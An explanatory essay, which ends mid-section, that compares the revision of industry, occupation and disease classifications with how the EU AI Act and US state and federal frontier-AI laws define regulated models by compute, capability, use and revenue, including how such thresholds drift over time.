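# Defining regulated AI systems: what the revision of industry, occupation and disease classifications teaches

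## What official classifications are and how AI is defined in law today

An official classification is a set of categories, issued by a public authority, with rules that place every case in exactly one of them. Governments use classifications to count businesses by industry, workers by occupation and deaths by cause, and statistical agencies have written and revised them for more than a century. The European Union and several American states have now written categories for AI into law, such as "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and "frontier model", and what a company must do depends on whether its model, or the company itself, falls inside one.

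The legal categories for AI are only a few years old, and their drafters have little experience with them. Statisticians have a good deal of experience with classifications, and have measured how badly drawn or badly revised categories affected their figures. How much of that experience applies to AI law depends on what the two kinds of category have in common.

### The parts of a classification

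The United States, Canada and Mexico share the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). In the American version, a shop that bakes bread from flour and sells it over the counter has the code 311811, "Retail Bakeries", and counts as a manufacturer in industry statistics. The code's leading digits show its place in a hierarchy: 31 stands for manufacturing, 311 for food manufacturing, 3118 for bakeries and tortilla makers, and 31181 for bread and bakery products.

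The unit that receives a code is normally a single business location, which statisticians call an establishment. A company that owns a flour mill, three bakeries and a separate head office therefore has five units, and they do not all get the same code.

The criterion is the property used to sort the units. NAICS sorts by production process, so a shop that bakes bread from flour counts as manufacturing, while one that sells bread baked elsewhere counts as retail trade, even though customers may see no difference between them.

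Real shops seldom fit one description, so a classification also needs counting rules, which are written instructions for measuring or coding a case so that different people reach the same result. Suppose the bakery adds tables and sells coffee and sandwiches. Agencies code the establishment by its primary activity, which they usually determine from shares of revenue. If table service comes to bring in most of the revenue, the shop moves to food services, even though it still bakes. Other rules are part of the definition. The NAICS description of a retail bakery requires that the shop bake from flour and not from prepared dough, so a shop that only finishes frozen dough does not qualify.

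All of this applies to one version of a classification, a dated edition in force for a stated period. The current edition of NAICS is the 2022 edition. Figures for the same industry in different years may use different editions, and a reader who does not check may mistake a change in the definition for a change in the economy.

### The main schemes

NAICS replaced older national systems in 1997, including an American one from the 1930s. The three countries' statistical authorities maintain it jointly and revise it every five years. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, issues the official text. The 2022 US edition has about a thousand industries at its most detailed level.

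Its worldwide counterpart is the International Standard Industrial Classification of All Economic Activities (ISIC), which the United Nations maintains. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Introduction to ISIC*, most countries have used ISIC directly or derived a national classification from it since the original version of 1948. The current version is the fifth revision. The UN also publishes correspondence tables, which show which categories in one classification match those in another. Some link successive editions of ISIC, and others link ISIC to NAICS and to NACE, the European Union's industry classification.

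The United States classifies occupations with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which the Office of Management and Budget issues and the Bureau of Labor Statistics does much of the work to produce. Its 2018 edition has 867 detailed occupations. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, maintains the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), whose current edition, ISCO-08, has 436 groups at the lowest level. Both classify jobs, regardless of the qualifications of the people who hold them, so a trained chemist who drives a taxi is classified as a taxi driver.

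The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the oldest of the five. It began as a list of causes of death, adopted in 1893, and the World Health Organization has maintained it since 1948. It now covers illness as well as death, and hospitals, insurers and statisticians all use it. The eleventh revision, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022, but countries adopt it at their own pace and many still code under ICD-10.

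### Training compute and tested ability

AI laws identify the most advanced models using two main kinds of criteria, which measure either what went into a model or what the finished model can do.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, over and over while it processes data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. (Statutes tend to write "integer or floating-point operations", so that a developer who trains with whole numbers is caught as well.) For today's language models a simple estimate is

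training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or fragment of a word in the training data. For each token the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to produce a prediction, and roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

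The main figures in current law are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the second ten times the first. A modern AI chip in a well-run data centre might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, points out that developers can measure compute, regulators can verify it, and both can estimate it before training starts, so a company knows early whether the law will cover its model. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The paper warns that definitions built on nested proxies can easily stop serving their purpose, especially as better methods produce more capability from the same compute.

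A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a duty or safeguard applies. It comes closer to what lawmakers care about, but a model can be tested only after it is built, and people have to agree on the test. The drafter can name specific tests and scores, or describe the ability in general terms and let whoever applies the law decide how to measure it.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, used both a test of ability and a test of computing operations. Its main definition of a "dual-use foundation model" was based largely on what a model could do, for example "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical or biological weapons. Companies could hardly have judged for themselves whether their models met that description, so the order set interim thresholds for its reporting duties until the Commerce Department wrote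 technical conditions. The duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 10²⁶ has become the standard American figure.

### The AI definitions in force and proposed

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Revenue" means gross revenue, counted together with affiliated companies.

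| Law or bill | Category | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI system | Machine-based; works with some autonomy; infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions | In force; amended July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | Shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | In force; amended July 2026 |
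| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; or a decision of the European Commission | In force; amended July 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties above $500 million annual revenue | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier model | Follows California's definition; $500 million revenue test | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
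| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million annual revenue | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |

The European categories cover both models, which are trained networks, and systems, which are the working products around them, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications. Most systems contain no general-purpose model. The definition of "AI system" is wide because it sets the scope of the whole Act. Most of the Act's duties for systems depend on narrower categories within it, especially "high-risk".

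Under the EU AI Act, the legal test for whether a model poses systemic risk is "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only raises a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the category, even one below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, test results and the number of users. Under the American statutes, by contrast, a model at or below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, whatever its capabilities.

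*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and listed as in force in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, amends the AI Act to simplify how it applies. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cobalt, so copies of the Act from before that summer are out of date. An AI system can be high-risk because it serves as a "safety component" of a product, and one amendment reclassifies systems by redefining that term. The lawmakers judged the old definition so unclear that it could cover harmless systems. The adopted text, printed in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), limits the term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes those meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance.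 The provider determines the intended purpose, which leaves much of the classification to the company with the most at stake.

In the United States, California set the pattern with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and calls it a "frontier model" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to the codified text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model or begun to, and a "large frontier developer" also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.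 Only large frontier developers have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

New York adopted almost the same definition as California, but only after amending its original law. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to the New York State Senate text, and included a clause on models distilled from larger ones. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written for companies preparing to comply, therefore set aside the statute "as literally enacted" and analysed the promised version, which replaced the cost test with a $500 million revenue test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, dates the governor's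 signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final law follows California on which models it covers. In the three months between the two signatures, the enacted definition differed from the one people were planning for.

Illinois followed in July. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the same two-level structure, with most obligations on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three statutes apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer. The same briefing puts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations, though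 it cites projections of about 30 by 2027.

Federal law has no equivalent definition yet. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary testing arrangement for "frontier models" without giving a compute figure, and Crowell & Moring report that it left the choice to the director of the National Security Agency. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June and then a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to committee on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later a cosponsor was still pressing for a September markup, at which the committee would amend and vote on the bill.

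The sponsors kept the draft's model category in the bill but changed its company categories. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the draft required a company to have $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, a condition no state had imposed. For large developers, the draft used the states' figure of $500 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the revenue requirement for the lowest tier and adds spending requirements for the higher tiers. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

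"Large frontier developer" would therefore mean different things under the federal bill and California's law. A young laboratory that has trained a frontier model, spent $2 billion on AI and earns $100 million a year would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under California's law. An established company that has also trained a frontier model, with $600 million in annual revenue and $400 million of AI spending over three years, would be one only under California's law. The difference matters in part because the bill is meant to displace the state rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets of the bill's preemption clause, which would bar states from regulating the same matters.

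The definition of "frontier model" is more uniform within the United States, but it does not match the European category. The model in the worked example above, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU but would not be a frontier model under any American statute in the table.

### Describing and imposing duties

The main difference between these two worlds is one of purpose. Statisticians build categories to describe, and legislators build them to impose duties.

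A statistical classification has to give every establishment a code, so its drafters add a residual category for those that fit nowhere else. The frontier laws need only one boundary. They define the models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute and leave the thousands below that threshold unsorted. This is sensible for a law about catastrophic risk, but it means the legal categories should not be expected to provide a census of AI.

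Mistakes also have different consequences in law than in statistics. If a clerk codes a bakery as a café, two totals are each off by one, and an opposite mistake elsewhere may cancel the error. A developer's mistake about which side of a legal line its model is on isn't offset in this way. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how, when a definition is unclear, some companies comply out of caution with rules that do not bind them, while others are punished for breaking rules they did not know applied. The public is also less well protected, and there is more litigation. Drafters of AI law therefore have reason to want a sharper boundary than statisticians need, even if it is less accurate, which largely explains why legislators settled on a number as crude as 10²⁶.

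People may also change their behavior once they know where the line is. A baker gains nothing from being counted as a manufacturer in a statistical table. A developer, by contrast, avoids substantial work by staying just under a compute threshold, and it also holds the training records that show how much compute it used.

The contrast has limits, because statistical categories are also used for other purposes. The UN Statistics Division notes that ISIC is "increasingly used for non-statistical purposes". In the United States, the Small Business Administration sets the size limits for a "small business" by NAICS code, so a firm's code can decide whether it may bid for certain government contracts. US hospitals' payments depend on the diagnosis codes they record. In both cases, a descriptive category has legal or financial consequences it was not designed for. These cases are probably the closest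 precedents for what AI regulators now face.

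## Choosing the unit and the criterion

Before writing any categories, a drafter has to decide what the classification will sort and by which property. The United States reconsidered both decisions in the 1990s, when it replaced its Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) with the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), and officials published their reasoning during the process.

### From mixed criteria to one

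The SIC grouped some businesses by how they produced things and others by how customers saw the products, as Murphy explains in *Introducing the North American Industry Classification System* (1998). Either approach is reasonable on its own, but because the SIC used both, a user comparing two industries could not tell whether the boundary between them reflected a difference in technology or in the market.

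Schmitt and Rossetti, who represented the Department of Transportation on the committee that revised the SIC in 1987, described the trouble in *S.I.C. Pursuits* (1987). The SIC coded in-house support units ("auxiliaries") by the business they served, so a grocery chain's own trucking subsidiary counted as grocery stores, while a local trucking firm with many customers counted as trucking. If the chain sold the subsidiary, the trucking industry could appear to grow even though the same trucks supplied the same shops. The committee also argued at length over software, which had been a service when programmers wrote it to order but looked more like a manufactured good once shops sold it in shrink-wrap. Schmitt and Rossetti warned that the much-reported shift from manufacturing to services was partly due to such changes in what counted as a good or a service, and to manufacturers buying in work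 they used to do themselves.

In 1992 the Office of Management and Budget set up an interagency committee to rethink industry classification from a "fresh slate". The committee separated two approaches that the SIC had mixed. A production-oriented classification groups businesses that use similar technology, materials and labour, while a market-oriented one groups products that buyers use for similar purposes or substitute for one another. Public comments were divided between the two approaches.

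The Office of Management and Budget's *Standard Industrial Classification Replacement* (1994) set out the argument that settled the matter, starting from the unit being classified. A business location can report its inputs and output together, which economists need to measure productivity. But most products come from many kinds of location, and many locations sell several products, so no grouping of locations gives the total output of a product. The committee concluded that a classification of producing units should group them by how they produce, and it promised a separate grouping of products for people who study markets.

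The unit therefore came first and narrowed the choice of criterion. The committee kept the establishment as its unit, and the official definition of an establishment includes the practical condition that data on the location exist or can be meaningfully compiled.

Sorting by production alone reclassified many businesses. The Office of Management and Budget's *1997 North American Industry Classification System* (1997) gives the example of a carmaker's data-processing centre, which the SIC had counted as car manufacturing. NAICS groups it with other data-processing businesses because the work is the same. Three private commenters and a state agency objected that manufacturing would appear to lose jobs. The office answered that sales to outsiders by auxiliaries (units that mainly serve their own company) had grown from $64 billion in 1987 to $142 billion in 1992, and that those sales were being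 credited to the wrong industries. It kept the new rule, and the Census Bureau agreed to code auxiliaries both ways for 1997 so that users could link the new figures to the old.

Using the production rule as the only criterion splits the familiar software industry across four or five sectors. In the manual entry that Murphy reproduces, a software publisher belongs to the information sector, a plant that duplicates the disks to manufacturing, a firm that writes programs for particular clients to professional services, and a reseller to wholesale or retail trade.

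The rule also left more room for judgement than its wording suggests. The office merged two kinds of sawmill because cutting hardwood and cutting softwood are much the same process. In the same notice, it regrouped furniture makers by whether they make household or office furniture instead of whether they work in wood or metal, and it said this too was consistent with the production principle. A customer would surely recognise that second grouping sooner than an engineer would. The committee had developed a "heterogeneity index" to test whether the establishments in an industry share a production process, but meant it to support expert judgement, not replace it.

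### Flu shots and the product classification

The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024) uses flu shots to show that NAICS cannot give the total for a product that several industries provide. A patient can get a flu shot from a doctor's office, a hospital or a walk-in clinic, which belong to three different industries, and each industry's total also includes everything else it does. Measuring all the flu shots provided requires a second scheme, the North American Product Classification System (NAPCS), which groups outputs by the demand they meet, regardless of who produces them.

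The second scheme arrived late. Officials began preliminary work on service products in 1993 but dropped it because rebuilding the industry classification took all the agencies' resources. They restarted in 1999 with the Office of Management and Budget's *Economic Classification Policy Committee; Initiative to Create a Product Classification System*. By then the service sectors of NAICS produced about 45 percent of private-sector GDP but had no product classification, while manufacturing had more than 12,000 product categories. Officials planned to have some service products ready for the 2002 economic census and a complete system for 2007. Users who had relied on the SIC's market-based groupings therefore had only a partial replacement for up to a decade.

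NAPCS has since helped with what Schmitt and Rossetti called a "Catch-22". An agency needs data to show that a new activity is large enough for its own industry, but has no data because the activity has no code. In 2021 five commenters disagreed with a decision not to create industries for makers of biobased products and renewable chemicals. The Office of Management and Budget stood by the decision in *North American Industry Classification System* (2021), because the industries looked too small for agencies to publish figures on and creating them would have broken existing series. It approved new product codes instead, so that agencies could start collecting data.

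AI regulators could use the same method by requiring developers to report some property of their models, such as how many autonomous agents run on each, for a few years before deciding whether any duty should depend on it.

### How "online" stopped being a category

NAICS initially allowed categories based on technology. For the 2002 edition, the Office of Management and Budget's *North American Industry Classification System* (2001) added detail to capture the fast-growing electronic markets in which businesses traded with each other. It also divided retailers without stores more finely and separated internet publishers from other publishers. The results could look strange, since a company that published atlases on paper was a book publisher, while one that published them on the web was in a different industry.

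The distinction was defensible at the time. A web retailer in 2002 typically had a warehouse and no shop, and it needed different premises and staff from a hardware store. But retailers of both kinds later began selling both online and in shops. In 2020 the Economic Classification Policy Committee, the interagency group that had designed NAICS, asked the public whether it was still useful to separate businesses by mode of delivery.

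The committee's answer was no, and the Office of Management and Budget's *North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Updates for 2022* (2021) gives the reasons. The internet had gone from "a specialized activity to a generic method of delivery", so using it no longer marked a separate production process. Retailers also increasingly sold through several channels at once and reported this in different ways.

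The 2022 edition removed the distinction from three sectors:

- In retail, the committee abolished the line between stores and other sellers. The Small Business Administration (2022) counted 42 retail industries that received a piece of the old code for electronic shopping and mail order. The Census Bureau (2024) uses hardware as its example: hardware sold online or by mail now goes with hardware sold in stores, in an industry renamed from "Hardware Stores" to "Hardware Retailers".
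- In wholesale, business-to-business electronic markets merged with other agents and brokers.
- In information, the code for internet publishing, internet broadcasting and search portals disappeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists newspaper and periodical publishers among the industries that took over its contents. Streaming services and social networks joined broadcasters in a new subsector, and search portals stayed beside libraries and archives.

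The committee kept technology as a criterion where it still went with a different way of working. Vending machine operators kept their own industry. Radio and television stations kept an industry group separate from streaming, because owning transmission infrastructure and controlling public spectrum is still a distinctive way to produce. The committee dropped the "online" distinction because it no longer went with a different way of working.

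Hardly anyone outside government took part in the decision. Only three of the 63 submissions in 2020 dealt with electronic shopping, of which two wanted some kind of change and one opposed it. When the Office of Management and Budget published the full proposal in 2021, one commenter supported the change and a couple mildly opposed it because the data would be less useful for some purposes. The office adopted it unchanged that December.

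The objectors' concern was reasonable, since anyone following online retail as an industry lost the data series. But the Census Bureau still collects e-commerce sales figures separately in its retail surveys. Statisticians now treat selling online as a characteristic of a retailer rather than a separate category of retailer.

A category based on a technology is useful while only a minority of businesses use the technology and those businesses differ from the rest. As more businesses adopt it, the category grows and then stops distinguishing one kind of business from another. In its last years, the electronic shopping code covered sellers of hardware, shoes and sports equipment that had little in common except a website or a catalogue. The category "software that contains AI" will probably lose its usefulness in the same way.

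An outdated category does more harm in a law than in a statistical classification. NAICS could keep an outdated industry for several years with no worse result than some muddled tables. But if a law applies to everyone who uses a certain technology, and everyone comes to use it, a rule written for a few specialists will cover the whole economy, even though no legislator chose that.

### From listed techniques to inference

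The European Union began with a list of technologies. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that its developers had built with at least one technique from an annex, and that could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules written down by specialists;
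- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Such a list is attractive because developers know which techniques they used. But the third group covered methods that engineers and statisticians had used for decades, so on a literal reading an ordinary sales forecast could be an AI system. The list could also be too narrow, because a new technique would not be covered until somebody added it. The Commission wanted the power to update the annex itself, which suggests that it expected the list to become outdated.

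The EU's member states, meeting in the Council, agreed on a narrower version in December 2022. To separate AI more clearly from simpler software, they dropped the annex and the statistical group and wrote the other two groups into the definition. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and removed techniques from the definition. Its text stayed close to the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Governments often copy OECD definitions, although they are not binding.

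The OECD was by then rewriting its own text. Its 2019 definition described a machine-based system that, for objectives defined by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The version adopted in November 2023 differs in four ways that matter:

- The objectives may be "explicit or implicit", because a system can acquire an objective from its training data without anyone having written it down.
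- "Content" joins the list of outputs, so that text and image generators clearly qualify.
- The system must infer from its input how to generate its outputs.
- The text recognises that some systems go on adapting after deployment.

EU negotiators reached political agreement a month later and used most of this wording. Under Article 3(1) of the final Act, an AI system is machine-based, works with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after release still qualifies. The definition doesn't specify a level of autonomy, and nearly all software produces outputs of some kind, so it is mainly the word "infers" that excludes ordinary software.

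The Act's preamble helps a little by excluding systems that only execute rules defined entirely by people, and by naming machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference. So two of the three groups from 2021 remain as aids to interpretation.

The EU moved in the same direction as the NAICS committee, from a technology to something more general, but lost more clarity in doing so. The committee could fall back on a criterion it had used since 1997. The EU replaced a list that a developer could check quickly with a definition that depends on a verb that needs interpretation, and the Commission later had to issue guidance on what falls outside it. In practice this vagueness does limited harm, because a program that falls inside the definition often has few or no obligations unless its use is high-risk.

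### Which unit to regulate

The 2021 proposal's only unit was the system, which it classified by intended purpose. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which have no particular purpose until someone builds a product on them. Legislators were already discussing the problem when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the end of the negotiations they had added the model as a second unit with its own duties.

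Five units are plausible for an AI law, and each suits a different kind of harm.

| Unit | Catches | Misses | Cost to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The product people meet, with its tools and safeguards | Dangers that exist before there is a product | High in total: very many systems, which change often |
| Model | The common source of many systems | Abilities added by tools or by combining models | Low to moderate: few large models, with good records |
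| Model family | Versions that share an origin | Differences between a strong version and a weak one | Moderate: needs a rule about descent |
| Developer | Conduct that spans models, such as security and internal use | Capable models from small companies; changes made by others | Low: accounts exist, though affiliates complicate them |
| Use | The setting in which a decision affects someone | Abilities that no one has declared a use for | High: many users, and purposes are partly a matter of say-so |

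The statisticians' condition that records must exist for the unit is hard to meet with any one of these units. Developers log computing operations for each training run, accountants record revenue for the company, and harm occurs in a particular use, often at another company. That is a good reason for the American statutes to use two units, testing the model by its training compute and the developer by its revenue. Including the developer also fits the statutes' content, since a published safety framework describes an organisation's behaviour rather than one model's.

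Models used only inside a laboratory are a close counterpart to auxiliaries. The carmaker's data centre was not counted as data processing because it served its owner and not the market. A laboratory can use a powerful model for its own research for months without selling access to it, and a law that covers only products on the market does not apply to that model. California's SB 53 does apply, because it covers any developer that trains a frontier model, and the largest developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

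Model families raise the opposite difficulty, because one thing may be counted several times. A developer may derive a small, cheap version, a version for programmers and monthly updates from one expensive training run. If each counts as a new model, the developer repeats its paperwork for trivial changes, but if the whole family counts once, a version that has changed a great deal may never be reviewed again. The problem is easier to handle in NAICS, since a bakery stays at one address and can be coded again at the next survey. Every AI law needs a rule on when a changed model becomes a new one, whichever unit the law names.

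### Which property to sort by

| Criterion | Catches | Misses | Cost to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Anything built by a listed method, whatever its size | New methods; it also sweeps in harmless software | Low per case, but the list needs upkeep |
| Training compute | The largest training efforts, before they finish | Efficiently trained models; small specialised ones | Low: the developer has the figures |
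| Capability | Models that can do the dangerous thing, however trained | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | High: tests are costly and open to dispute |
| Use | Settings where errors hurt people | General models with no declared purpose | Moderate per case, high in total |
| Revenue | Companies that can afford the duties | Well-funded companies with few sales | Low: accounts exist |

Revenue differs from the other criteria because it measures a company's ability to comply and gives almost no information about danger. It makes sense as a second filter to spare small companies, but would make little sense alone.

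*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also discusses other possible criteria, including the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the number of users. The first two are as objective as compute, but compute tracks performance more closely and is hard to manipulate, so the paper treats them mainly as backups. The number of users is a partial guide to the scale of possible harm but a poor guide to its kind.

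A more unusual criterion in the paper is how well regulators understand a model. The Toxic Substances Control Act works this way for chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that are or have been manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on the list is "new" and needs clearance. A similar AI law would remove models from the frontier category as they became familiar. This is the only one of these criteria that would shrink its own category over time. But someone would still have to decide what counts as familiar, and a model may change every month, unlike a chemical, which has a fixed formula.

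Drafters can also combine criteria, and whether they join them with "or" or "and" makes a large difference to what is covered. California's SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, used each in turn before the governor vetoed it in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model that exceeded the compute threshold *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model that did. The final version covered a model only if it exceeded the same threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the "or" guarded against missing capable models as training became more efficient, while the "and" guarded against covering cheap models as computing costs fell.

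The SIC used one criterion for some categories and another for others, which is different from combining criteria openly. The EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk is closer to the SIC's approach. One model may be in it because of its training compute and another because the Commission weighed its test results and number of users. That is acceptable in a law, where each developer needs to know only its own position. But a rise in the number of such models would be hard to interpret, because they would have qualified for different reasons.

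### Use or measurable inputs

The main dispute over criteria is between people who would regulate AI by its use and people who prefer inputs anyone can measure. Governor Newsom argued for regulating by use when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would have put strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

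The 2022 revision of NAICS gives some indirect support to defining regulated systems by their use. Ranking job applicants is the same activity whether a neural network or a spreadsheet does it, so a duty attached to hiring keeps its meaning when the technology spreads or changes. Use is the most durable criterion in the table. It also exempts the great majority of applications, in which mistakes do little harm.

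Those who prefer inputs reply that the worst dangers don't depend on a model's declared use. A model that can give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant or a thief copies it before it goes on sale. Regulators need to reach such a model before anyone can test what it does, and compute, though crude, is the measure available by then. Classifying models directly by risk would not help, because *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* ranks risk as even harder to measure than capability.

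Much of the disagreement disappears once the harm is specified. Discrimination in hiring arises from the setting in which a model is used, and the model's size hardly matters. Whether a model can help with weapons depends on its capabilities and hardly at all on the customer's stated purpose. A criterion suited to one of these harms will therefore work badly for the other. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk that still sorts models by training compute, and his objection about small specialised models applies to it as well.

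The flu-shot example suggests using two classifications, each with one clear criterion, rather than a single classification that compromises between the two criteria. The EU does roughly this, classifying AI systems by use and models by capability. The designers of NAPCS also insisted that users be able to link its products to the industries that make them. For AI, the equivalent would be a register that lists the model each high-risk system runs on. A regulator who learned of a flaw in a model could then find the hospitals and banks that depend on that model.

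## Setting a compute threshold and deciding how it should move

A law that uses training compute as its criterion needs a threshold, and that threshold will go out of date. American officials have decades of experience with outdated legal thresholds. Two especially useful cases are the size limits for small businesses and the export limits on fast computers.

### Small-business size standards

Officials use the term "size standards" for the limits that govern bidding for small-business contracts. The Small Business Administration's *Small Business Size Standards* (2026), a rule proposed in August, describes the current system and a plan to replace it. At present, 102 levels cover 978 industries. About half the industries have a limit on annual receipts, from $2.25 million for some farms to $47 million. Nearly all the others have a limit of 100 to 1,500 employees.

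The oldest of these numbers had little analysis behind them. The 500-employee limit came from a Second World War agency that steered military contracts to small manufacturers, and it still applies in many industries. A methodology paper that accompanies the proposal, also titled *Small Business Size Standards* (2026), quotes a 1957 congressional report, which found that officials had come to accept the figure "for the want of a better definition". In 1954 the Small Business Administration added a limit of $1 million in receipts for businesses outside manufacturing. Inflation adjustments have since raised it to $9 million, which is the most common receipts limit today.

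The agency adjusts the dollar limits for inflation at least once every five years. It now argues that this was never enough, because workers have become more productive. A firm with the same staff as in 1954 sells far more, even after inflation, and so may lose its small status without having grown in any ordinary sense. The proposed index uses gross domestic product (GDP) per employed person, in current dollars:

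new limit = old limit × (GDP per employee now ÷ GDP per employee at the last adjustment).

Adjusting for inflation alone turns $1 million in 1954 into $9.7 million in early 2026, which holds the purchasing power of a firm's sales constant. The new index turns it into $30.6 million, which comes closer to holding the size of the firm's staff constant. The agency had to decide what "the same size" meant before it could do the calculation.

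The proposal would also regroup the industries into 338 categories, count employees wherever the law allows, and abolish the upper caps. A firm that writes software for clients, for example, could have receipts of $531 million, up from $34 million, and still count as small. The total number of small businesses would grow by only 114,541, or less than 2 percent, because most firms are far from their limit. But about 37,000 of the newly eligible firms held federal contracts in 2025, worth more than $71 billion, so the number of firms a change reclassifies can be a poor guide to how much money it affects. The agency took comments until 20 November 2026, according to SmallGovCon (2026), a blog on federal contracting, and the changes are not final.

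The agency almost never lowers its limits, and it has cited both good and bad economic conditions as reasons not to. In its second five-year review, which ended in 2023, it raised 436 standards. Its analysis suggested that another 492 could be lowered, but it lowered none of them, citing the pandemic, as it had cited the 2007–2009 recession in its first review. Across both reviews it lowered three standards out of more than 1,000, to keep potentially dominant firms from counting as small. The new method yields lower limits for 45 categories, but the agency again proposes no cuts, partly on the grounds that they would "stifle the economic growth now underway".

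Bakeries show how this works. A retail bakery currently counts as small with up to 500 employees and a commercial bakery with up to 1,000. The proposal puts them in one category, and the new formula gives that category a limit of 900. Because the agency will not lower the commercial limit, the whole category gets 1,000, and the limit for retail bakeries doubles.

A likely reason for this ratchet is that a firm about to lose its status knows what it will lose, while the firms that would gain from a cut are scattered and may not notice. AI regulators should expect pressure in the same direction, because raising a compute threshold frees some developers from duties, while lowering it imposes duties on companies that had none.

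### Export limits on computer speed

The United States has also set legal thresholds for computing itself. In the 1990s its export rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. (Training compute is a total number of operations, not a rate.) A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a group of countries including China, India and Russia.

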